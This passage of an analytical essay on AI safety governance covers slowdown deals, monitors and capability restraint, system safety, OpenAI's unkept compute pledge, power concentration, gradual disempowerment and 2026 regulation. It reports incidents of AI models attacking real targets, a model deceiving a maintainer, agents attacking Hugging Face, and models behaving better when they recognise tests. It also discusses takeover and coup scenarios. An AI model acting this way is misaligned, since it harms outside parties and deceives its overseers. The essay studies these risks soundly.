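Plan A's data centres would also make a renewed race faster if the two countries failed to destroy them. The summary is favourable to the plan but raises the concern that it does too little to encourage safety research, even though the plan depends on somebody solving alignment.

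An American slowdown could be a first step towards either plan. Dean and Larsen want the government to use the year gained by a 15 percent compute cap to put one of them in place. In *AI 2040*, the agreement with China comes before serious American regulation, but Lifland and colleagues later wrote that it may be good to start in the US. Lifland also hopes an early American pause would show China that the US is serious.

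China might still refuse to sign. The AI Futures Project expects China to see the benefits of a deal, since it is behind and would otherwise fall further behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten China's trade to get it to agree to a mutual deal. China would therefore probably want the deal to reduce the compute advantage that makes it feasible for the US to slow down. Plan S might suit China better because, as Scher and colleagues admit, it would give up the American lead, but that would also make it harder for an American president to sign.

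## What technical safeguards need from institutions

A slowdown gives researchers time to develop better safeguards, but a safeguard that works in a laboratory doesn't yet protect anyone. For example, once researchers have invented a monitor that detects when an AI agent is trying to break into a computer system, the companies with dangerous agents still have to adopt it. Their engineers have to apply it correctly, including to the agents that work inside the company as well as those that customers use. Someone independent has to check that the companies have done this. When the monitor raises an alarm, someone has to stop the agent, and perhaps stop the company from training a stronger one.

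### From a method to protection

Technical research can help with all of these steps, but it can complete only the first on its own, and even that requires money and chips.

| Step | What research can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A method exists | The method, with evidence of where it works | Funding and compute for the research |
| Developers adopt it | A cheaper version that is easier to use | A reason to use it when rivals don't |
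| Staff apply it correctly | Instructions, safe default settings, warnings of mistakes | Time and authority to follow them |
| Someone independent checks | Tests, and records that are hard to falsify | Access to the company and freedom from its influence |
| Someone acts on a warning | An early, clear warning or an automatic shutdown | The power to keep the system off |

Suppose the monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous actions. The companies that adopt it run 80 percent of the most capable agents, they apply it correctly to 90 percent of those, and their staff respond in time to 70 percent of alarms. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across agents, the monitor stops about half of them (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). A perfect monitor would add only half a percentage point, while responding to every alarm in time would raise the share stopped to 71 percent.

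That calculation leaves out independent checking because a company that honestly uses a good monitor protects people whether or not anyone checks. Checking keeps the other figures from getting worse. It also lets outsiders distinguish an honest company from one that only claims to use the monitor.

The amount of compute a safeguard uses has a large effect on whether labs adopt it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI gave this figure for its new monitoring in August. If all of a lab's research carried the same overhead, its chips would do about 83 percent as much research. In Gan's model, half the compute gives about 71 percent of the speed, so the lab would lose about a month of progress a year relative to a rival without the overhead. With a 2 percent overhead, it would lose less than four days. Reducing a safeguard's overhead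 may therefore protect more people than making it slightly more accurate.

Even a cheap safeguard costs something. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) gives this cost as one reason AI safety is not purely a technical problem. It adds that safety is a common good, which companies have too little incentive to pay for.

### A warning that nobody can act on

*Against racing to AGI* gives a detailed argument about the last step, using Carlsmith's simple picture of AI development. A developer's safety range is the level of capability up to which it can develop and deploy AI safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Safety research raises the range and capability research raises the frontier. The developer is safe while the frontier stays within the range. It uses tests and forecasts to find out where the two are.

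Suppose a test shows that the next model will be beyond the safety range. The developer then has to hold back until safety research catches up, which requires what Carlsmith calls capability restraint. If competitive pressure makes that impossible, the developer will build the model even though an accurate test has shown that it is dangerous.

A lot of safety research depends on developers being willing to stop. Tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI progress and audits for hidden goals produce warnings, which help only if someone acts on them. A tool that catches a model acting maliciously is useful only if somebody then withdraws the model. AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of a model that may be hostile, works only up to some level of capability, so a developer who relies on it must be able to stop there. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing undermines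 much of this research by making it harder to stop, although people who want to race often say that alignment research will keep the race safe.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much restraint matters. Suppose one new model in five is unsafe, and one test identifies 90 percent of the unsafe models while another identifies 99 percent. The table gives the share of all new models that are unsafe and are used anyway.

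| Developer holds back a model that fails | With the 90% test | With the 99% test |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2% | 0.2% |
| Half the time | 11% | 10.1% |
| Never | 20% | 20% |

The better test cuts the danger to a tenth if the developer always acts on the result, but it makes hardly any difference if the developer acts on it half the time.

Under this argument, safety research is still useful without restraint. Better alignment training raises the safety range directly, which helps even a developer who never stops. Engineers can use a bad test result to find and fix a fault, and a public warning may lead a government to create the missing restraint.

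Developers can also respond to test results with measures short of stopping. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rules therefore required stronger safeguards for release. The test result changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI had written the threshold, judged the evidence and chosen the safeguards, and the public had to trust it at every stage.

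### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that it makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, which the model often can't know. An email urging someone to open an attachment before a deadline may be ordinary office mail or the beginning of a fraud. That depends on the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never saw. A model that was certain never to help a fraudster would have to refuse to write emails. The paper finds the same difficulty in biology, where most of the questions that a weapon-maker would ask are ordinary ones.

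Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because developers are more comfortable not knowing about some of them. A developer can avoid bad press by training a model not to give offensive answers, but this kind of training can't fix the problem when criminals could misuse perfectly ordinary answers. A developer who found such a use would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that helps criminals.

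Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for material harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

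The case for safeguards inside the model has probably become stronger since 2024. A model that writes one email processes only a fragment of a fraud, but an agent that carries out a whole attack processes nearly all of it and could detect the attack, though an attacker might still divide the work among several agents. If a model would seek power whenever it got the chance, it is dangerous in any setting that gives it enough access. The model's own properties therefore matter a great deal for loss of control, but people still decide how much access it gets.

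In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology starts from system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience of accidents in systems partly run by software, such as aircraft. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, for mistaking a model's reliability for safety. Engineers can measure the reliability of a single component, but safety is a property of the whole system, including the operators, the managers and the rules they work under.

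A system can be safe even when some of its components are unreliable. Weather forecasts are often wrong, for example, but aviation copes because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A system can also have an accident when every component does exactly what its designers specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies both points to recent AI.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a 2018 accident that shows what can go wrong when a company applies a safeguard badly. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safeguard was a test driver who was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking at a phone. American investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about the complacency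 that sets in when a machine does most of the work. A stricter instruction to watch the road would not have fixed those problems. An AI company relies on a similar safeguard when it asks one tired employee to approve thousands of an agent's actions.

Dobbe takes four conditions for controlling a process from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the limits the system must not cross, a way to observe the system, a good enough understanding of how it behaves, and the ability to change what it does. AI safety research contributes mostly to observation and understanding. This last ability is close to capability restraint, so engineers who study crashes and philosophers who study AI races have identified much the same gap.

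Even a well-designed system needs continuing attention. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that safety defences tend to decay, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates. If a company let 2 percent of its checks lapse every month, fewer than half would remain after three years (0.98^36 is about 0.48), though no single month would look alarming. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations, and systems for staff to report problems. All three are easy to do badly. A company may behave differently when it knows an audit is coming, and staff stop reporting problems if nobody follows up or if they expect to be punished.

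Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because nobody can state a system's safety requirements without knowing what it is for. He suggests using simpler, more specialised systems wherever safety is critical. That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but it helps less with a frontier developer's next model, which might do irreversible harm inside the company before anyone has chosen a use for it.

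### Is anyone relying on alignment alone?

The AI researcher Stephen Casper wrote in March 2025 that AI safety is a never-ending struggle and that the field should stop treating it as a technical problem to solve once. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did, and to reach some people who are malicious or reckless. Better alignment would only make their AI better at doing what they want. He thinks alignment could be enough for safety only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if systems that each did what their developers intended never caused a catastrophe together.

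Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. He argues that engineers have more or less solved "nuclear alignment", since power stations reliably make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but people are still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He wants the AI safety community to focus mainly on building government capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

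Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied under the post that hardly anyone in the field believes technical work is enough. He said that he often writes about the other problems, as do most of the alignment researchers he could think of, and that MIRI had moved entirely from technical alignment to governance. Casper answered that he was judging people by what they do, and that most researchers in areas such as interpretability act as if alignment were enough. Byrnes called this circular, because it picks out people who do technical work and then counts that work as evidence of their beliefs. Another commenter said they did technical research because they were best at it, but gave nearly all their donations to AI governance.

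Byrnes seems right that people who work on one part of a problem don't necessarily think the other parts are unnecessary. The charge fits companies better than individuals, because a company decides how to divide its whole budget and gains when the public thinks its own engineers can deliver safety. Casper later said that frontier companies and their allies were his intended audience.

The more important disagreement is whether alignment is still unsolved. Casper thought it more likely than not that existing methods were already good enough, and he doubted that people following the best safety practices of their time would ever set off a catastrophe. Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align than today's. Without a solution, he argues, more and more people will be able to build powerful AI that doesn't care whether humans live or die, and will make a lot of money from it. In his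 view, humanity must then either never build superintelligence, or find adequate safety practices and get everyone relevant to follow them. He considers all of these very hard.

Byrnes also makes a comparison with biology, where inventing high-security laboratories was worthwhile even though some scientists still study potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions. He wants some people to make such laboratories cheap and easy to use, others to get scientists to use them, and others to argue against the riskiest research. Casper agreed that the laboratories are good to have, but complained that AI companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies, and that progress on it can also bring dangerous AI sooner.

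Another reader questioned whether the struggle would never end, arguing that if people align AI much smarter than themselves, it could help them solve most of today's coordination problems, so the critical period would last a few decades at most. Casper replied that this assumes ordinary institutions will eventually lose control, which he thinks unlikely. Even if the reader is right, the institutions have to work during those decades, because that is when the irreversible mistakes would happen.

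Since that exchange, the evidence has increasingly supported Byrnes's view of the state of alignment. Even Pachocki, whose company has as much reason as any to call the problem solved, says no lab has solved it well enough. In two incidents that summer, models also did things their developers had tried to train them not to do. An earlier failure at OpenAI had much less to do with technology.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

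OpenAI made its four-year pledge in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the pledge, also said that managing the risks would require new institutions for governance.

The team lasted ten months, until its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI reassigned the other 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

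One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The promise could have meant 20 units every year, or 5 units a year for four years. It could also have meant 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth, so OpenAI could have been keeping its promise even if the team was getting only 1 percent when the company closed it. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team, and expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too.

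Nobody outside OpenAI could check, and its employees had reason to keep quiet because those who left had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

The team first lacked the compute to develop a method, and then nobody checked or enforced the commitment to supply it. Better technology alone would not have prevented this, because OpenAI already had the chips and the team had ambitious ideas that it couldn't pursue without them. Records of the kind Dean and Larsen propose could have revealed the shortfall within weeks, but only if somebody had first defined the 20 percent, and they would have changed nothing unless somebody could insist that the team receive it. An institution would have kept supplying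 the chips whoever was in favour, but the team depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. Most of Kahn's sources said that the team's shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

Even if the promise of a fifth of the compute had been kept in full, it might not have produced enough to solve alignment.

### The British test that reached a real target

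In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model attacked a real software project and tried to use deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes what happened when its staff replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when staff asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. The model evidently had the relevant information and didn't act on it. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

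Both the alignment training and the test setup had failed. Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because they want to know what it could do for someone who got around them. But with the safeguards off, little except containment protects everyone else, and this model could reach the outside world. Better technology could have prevented the incident, since a better-aligned model would have left the project alone, but nobody knew how to build one. Better cyber safeguards would have made no difference, because the testers would have switched them off too. Restricting the model's outside connection would have prevented the incident and needed no new research.

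This happened at a public body whose job is to check other people's models, which complicates the case for institutions. Independence doesn't make a tester careful, and testers need rules and inspection as much as developers do. The institute then investigated itself and published the results, as Dobbe recommends. It found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have occurred only because they recognised the test.

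### The attack on Hugging Face

Of the three cases, the attack on Hugging Face that summer by OpenAI's agents supports Byrnes most clearly. Nobody told the agents to attack. The failure began with their training, which, as Pachocki observed, had taught them a specific rule but not the spirit of the rest. A method that got models to apply what they had learned in unfamiliar situations would probably have prevented the attack, and no institution could have supplied one. Even if the best inspectors had confirmed that OpenAI was using the best training available, the agents could still have attacked.

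Still, OpenAI was running a large group of agents that it could not fully trust and that could reach other organisations' computers. A company that knows its alignment methods are unreliable can limit how many agents it runs together and what they can reach, and keep people ready to stop them. Those are technical measures too, but they slow the work down, and nobody outside OpenAI could require them or check that they were in place.

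OpenAI took stronger action in August. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. It paused some frontier training and introduced the monitoring with the 20 percent overhead. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. The warning at OpenAI led it to restrain itself for a while but did not bind any other company. Somebody would have to act on an earlier sign to prevent irreversible harm.

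Outsiders could not even be sure who was looking for such signs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the group that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the group in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

In November OpenAI let in independent assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for a secure place to work on the company's premises and for discussions with employees. They also cover conflicts of interest, disputes, and when the assessors may publish. An assessor with such access in 2023 could have asked the Superalignment team how many chips it had. But the arrangement is a pilot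 that OpenAI set up itself. Unless a law gives someone else the power to stop a training run, OpenAI's executives will decide what to do when an assessor tells them that a model is unsafe.

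## Harms that remain when AI systems do what their developers intend

Suppose researchers solved the technical problem, so that every AI system did what its developer wanted. OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, and no model would try to escape or take control for itself. This assumption is generous because, as the blogger dynomight points out in *The second system problem*, one careless developer could still ignore the solution.

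Even if everyone used a technical solution to AI safety, a few people could still use obedient systems to take power permanently. Competition could lead to a disaster that nobody chose, or people could slowly lose their influence because the economy and the state no longer depended on them.

### Taking power with obedient systems

A ruler who wants to abolish elections needs soldiers, officials and many other people who could refuse to help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people, each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The plot would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, it would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Real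 people influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, but replacing people with obedient machines still removes many chances to stop a coup.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, in the extreme case in a single person. A coup using such an army could come from a foreign enemy, from people at the company that built it, or from leaders already in office. Hacking would appeal to a foreign enemy because it would give them control of the weapons instead of just disabling them. Better computer security would help against hacking, but alignment would not help against the leaders or people at the company, and would make the army more reliable for whichever of them controlled it.

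A developer could train its systems to refuse unlawful orders as a technical safeguard against a coup. Someone would still have to decide which orders are unlawful, make sure the army bought only such systems, and prevent the government from retraining them.

Concentrated power may be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from it must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. An army of obedient AI systems would never change sides, and automated surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began. Foreign rivals might still bring down a dictatorship in one country, but a worldwide dictatorship would have none, and it might outlast its ruler if its AI systems kept following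 the ruler's instructions.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime can't imprison an AI agent that breaks the law, and the agent lacks the feelings that make officials fear punishment, so it isn't truly loyal. That gives a dictator good reason to avoid poorly aligned AI, but solving alignment would remove that reason. The paper also predicts that AI will leave regimes with many redundant and disaffected citizens. They could endanger a regime if they were able to revolt, but going on strike would achieve little because nobody would need their work.

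### Competition between well-behaved systems

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, they soon rejoin the others, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

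In the main story, competing firms sell software that manages companies. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all adopt it, and machines eventually replace most of the staff. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries begin trading mainly with one another. Regulators can't keep track, and because people are getting plenty of cheap goods, nobody can show a court that the companies have harmed consumers. By the time people realise that the companies are not preserving humanity's long-term survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

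Critch also describes versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in which banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Countries in the story that regulate strictly either loosen their rules or fall behind. The ending doesn't change because the pressure to produce more and faster remains.

However, these companies don't quite do what their owners want. Critch describes their real objectives as opaque products of training. AI that served its shareholders would warn them that they were about to run out of oxygen. Obedient systems could lead to the same outcome only if the owners accepted the danger themselves. A board might tell its AI to stop asking for approval because rival boards had already done so, even if every board would prefer that all the AIs kept asking.

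How far competition pushes companies and countries to neglect people depends on how much it costs to protect them. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits, while another spends 2 percent of its profits on protecting people and reinvests the rest. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown about 870-fold (1,000^0.98). If protection takes half its profits, the second has grown only about 32-fold. A government could easily require cheap protection, but expensive protection would last only if an agreement bound nearly everyone, because companies and countries that skipped it would soon own most of the economy.

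In Critch's "flash war" scenario, which requires less misalignment, two countries each set up a system that detects attacks and immediately retaliates with full force. One false alarm in either system kills everyone. Having an officer press the button makes no difference if the officer has orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. If each system has a 1 percent chance of such an alarm every year, the chance of war within 30 years is about 45 percent. More accurate detectors would reduce the danger, and so would an agreement to wait an hour before retaliating, which requires no new technology. Critch sees value in both improving the individual systems and reducing the pressures between their owners.

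### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that requires no coup, war or sudden jump in AI's abilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because economies and states depend on their work.
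3. If AI does the work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where the economy or the state already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People eventually can't command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

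People easily overlook the influence they have without trying, because they have always had it. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and skilled workers has good reason to run schools and keep its citizens reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which have less need to respond to their citizens.

For example, suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work, and people protest an unpopular law by working 10 percent less. The government loses 8 percent of its revenue. If people's work supplied only 5 percent of its revenue, the same protest would cost it half a percent.

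Companies would have their own reasons to replace people with AI. A company that checks every AI decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't. If students expect AI to take a job, they stop training for it, which leaves fewer trained workers and makes replacing people more necessary. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task, so workers could be getting raises not long before they became unemployable.

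Culture could change in a similar way. Very harmful ideologies used to have trouble lasting, because communities that adopted them tended to lose out to others. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, an ideology could thrive while the people living under it did badly.

People might be richer than ever and still have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now make more elaborate traditional art and distribute it more widely but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

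Aligned AI can still lead companies and governments to need people less. This can happen even when a company's AI raises profits and a tax office's AI collects taxes exactly as instructed.

The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting what AI may own or decide, speeding up democratic procedures, and measuring how much influence people still have. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them would fall behind. They also admit that nobody has a plausible concrete plan.

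### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that humans would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who could have AI invest it for them. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thinks competition creates a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned with them.

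Ownership might also be less secure than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Davidson agrees that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital, and therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If truthful superintelligent advisers warned them that they were about to lose control, a group that small could probably agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

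If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment is less of a separate danger, but hardly a smaller one for most people. People whose votes have no effect and who have no work to withhold gain little if a few dozen others still have power. His view also implies that a small group could end up in control without a coup or even a plan, simply by leaving the market alone.

Davidson adds that people could use AI to help them deal with the problem as it emerged. They would have to notice it while they still had influence, and rising wages would be a misleading sign. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. Voters who lost their jobs might well try to stop that progress, and they would have the best chance while governments still needed their support.

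Davidson and a reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* at LessWrong both raised another objection, that the argument is too abstract. Davidson gives a more concrete scenario, with about 20 frontier companies and several competing blocs of countries. In it, people who profit from handing control to AI adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and buy AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term downsides.

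Davidson calls such AI misaligned, even though it doesn't seek power. But a developer can deliberately build a flattering product because it sells, and that product misleads its users while doing what the developer intended. Much of the dispute over whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment is about whose wishes the AI follows.

### Fair shares and legitimate decisions

Bostrom also treats technical control as only part of the problem. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what people of any political outlook should care about more than usual if superintelligence is coming. They group their answers under efficiency, allocation, population and process. AI safety, which includes being able to ensure that superintelligent AI behaves as intended, is one of four items under efficiency. A government could achieve AI safety completely and still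 do badly on allocation and process.

One argument for sharing the benefits of AI is that everyone would bear its risks. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would be exposed to them too, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. This could be cheap. By one calculation, after about six doublings of the world economy, 5 percent of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A country that rich could transform poor people's lives with 0.1 percent of its output, so the most important thing is that it gives something. Making AI obedient doesn't ensure this, because obedient AI would be as good at withholding the money as at distributing it.

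They also worry about process, because AI could become so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. Consent would then be poor evidence that a deal was fair, and they suggest it might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Elections could also lose their meaning if digital minds had the vote, because whoever could afford the most copies might win.

Bostrom and colleagues are less firm about legitimacy than about distribution. They warn that AI could undermine consent, participation and accountability, but they recommend that decision-makers be wise, technically competent, fast and adaptable. They suggest that taking part in politics might seem "quaint and perverse" if human input only made decisions worse. They also want someone to be able to impose global surveillance, or establish a single world authority, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.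 Whoever had those powers would be well placed to keep them, so preventing a catastrophe this way could make permanently entrenched power more likely.

### Solving alignment first

One of Casper's readers suggested that aligned AI might be the best tool for dealing with these harms. Davidson expects truthful AI to help leaders reach agreements, and thinks that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also propose similar AI delegates. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient. Another replies that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment. Corrigible AI lets people correct it, though researchers use the word in different senses.

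The case for putting alignment first is that aligned AI systems would give institutions trustworthy help. Millions of capable assistants could draft laws, audit companies and negotiate treaties far faster than people can now. If alignment fails, even well-designed institutions may be unable to control AI systems.

Aligned AI could help people improve their institutions, but they would have to do so before someone used the same AI to take power. A system that can draft a fair constitution can also run a police state, and its developer has access to it first. Suppose that building institutions strong enough to prevent a coup takes three years even with AI's help, and that a coup has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each of those years. The chance of reaching the end of the three years without a successful coup is about 73 percent (0.9^3). Better institutions at the start would improve those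 odds, but people would have to build them without aligned AI.

Ordinary people would also need AI that works for them. An assistant that follows its developer's wishes may refuse to help organise a protest the developer opposes, and a government may keep the most capable systems for itself. Even if researchers make it possible to build an AI that is loyal to its user, they can't make anyone supply it.

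Good advice from AI helps only if people act on it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already understood the race they were in, but the companies kept racing. Truthful AI could still help by giving leaders better forecasts or new ways to check that rivals were keeping an agreement. But each side would also have a skilled AI negotiator seeking a larger share of the gains, and some leaders might prefer an adviser who told them what they wanted to hear.

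If some developers don't align their AI, the aligned systems also have to protect people from it. dynomight considers an AI guardian for this purpose and finds that many ways of keeping it safe would make it too weak. For example, a guardian that could only answer questions would lose to an AI that could act. The guardian would need a lead that nobody could overcome, or an alignment method that didn't make it less effective. Otherwise, its developer would have to order it to stop anyone else from building new AI, by whatever means necessary. An obedient guardian with that much power would give its developer lasting control over everyone else.

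## Which institutions exist and how they can fail

To prevent irreversible harm, an institution would need four things: independent access to developers' internal work, a legal duty on developers to report dangers to it, the power to stop a training run or keep a model out of use, and authority across borders. The reporting duty is needed because even on-site inspectors can't watch everything. As of December 2026, no institution has all four. The European Union comes closest, but its strongest power applies only to models that companies put on the European market.

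### Voluntary promises

Donald Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It says federal legislation might follow.

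The accord had no dates until 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies met that day with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports that a roadmap of technical controls, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, is due by the same date, and minimum internal controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also gives a January date for board reviews.

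A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Awkwardly, the auditors also start work a month before the minimum controls are due. Still, from 1 January any journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), a separate order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them.

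The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is also voluntary. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

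### Laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

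The law defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, although that is the kind of warning a regulator would most want. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes.

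The EU AI Act allows much larger penalties. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate the model, and order the company to withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth.

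These duties bind American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, as well as military and national security uses. A company in California could therefore keep a new model off the European market for months while using it to build its successor. California's law covers internal use, but it only requires companies to report on the risk, and gives no official the power to stop them.

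### METR's evaluators at Anthropic

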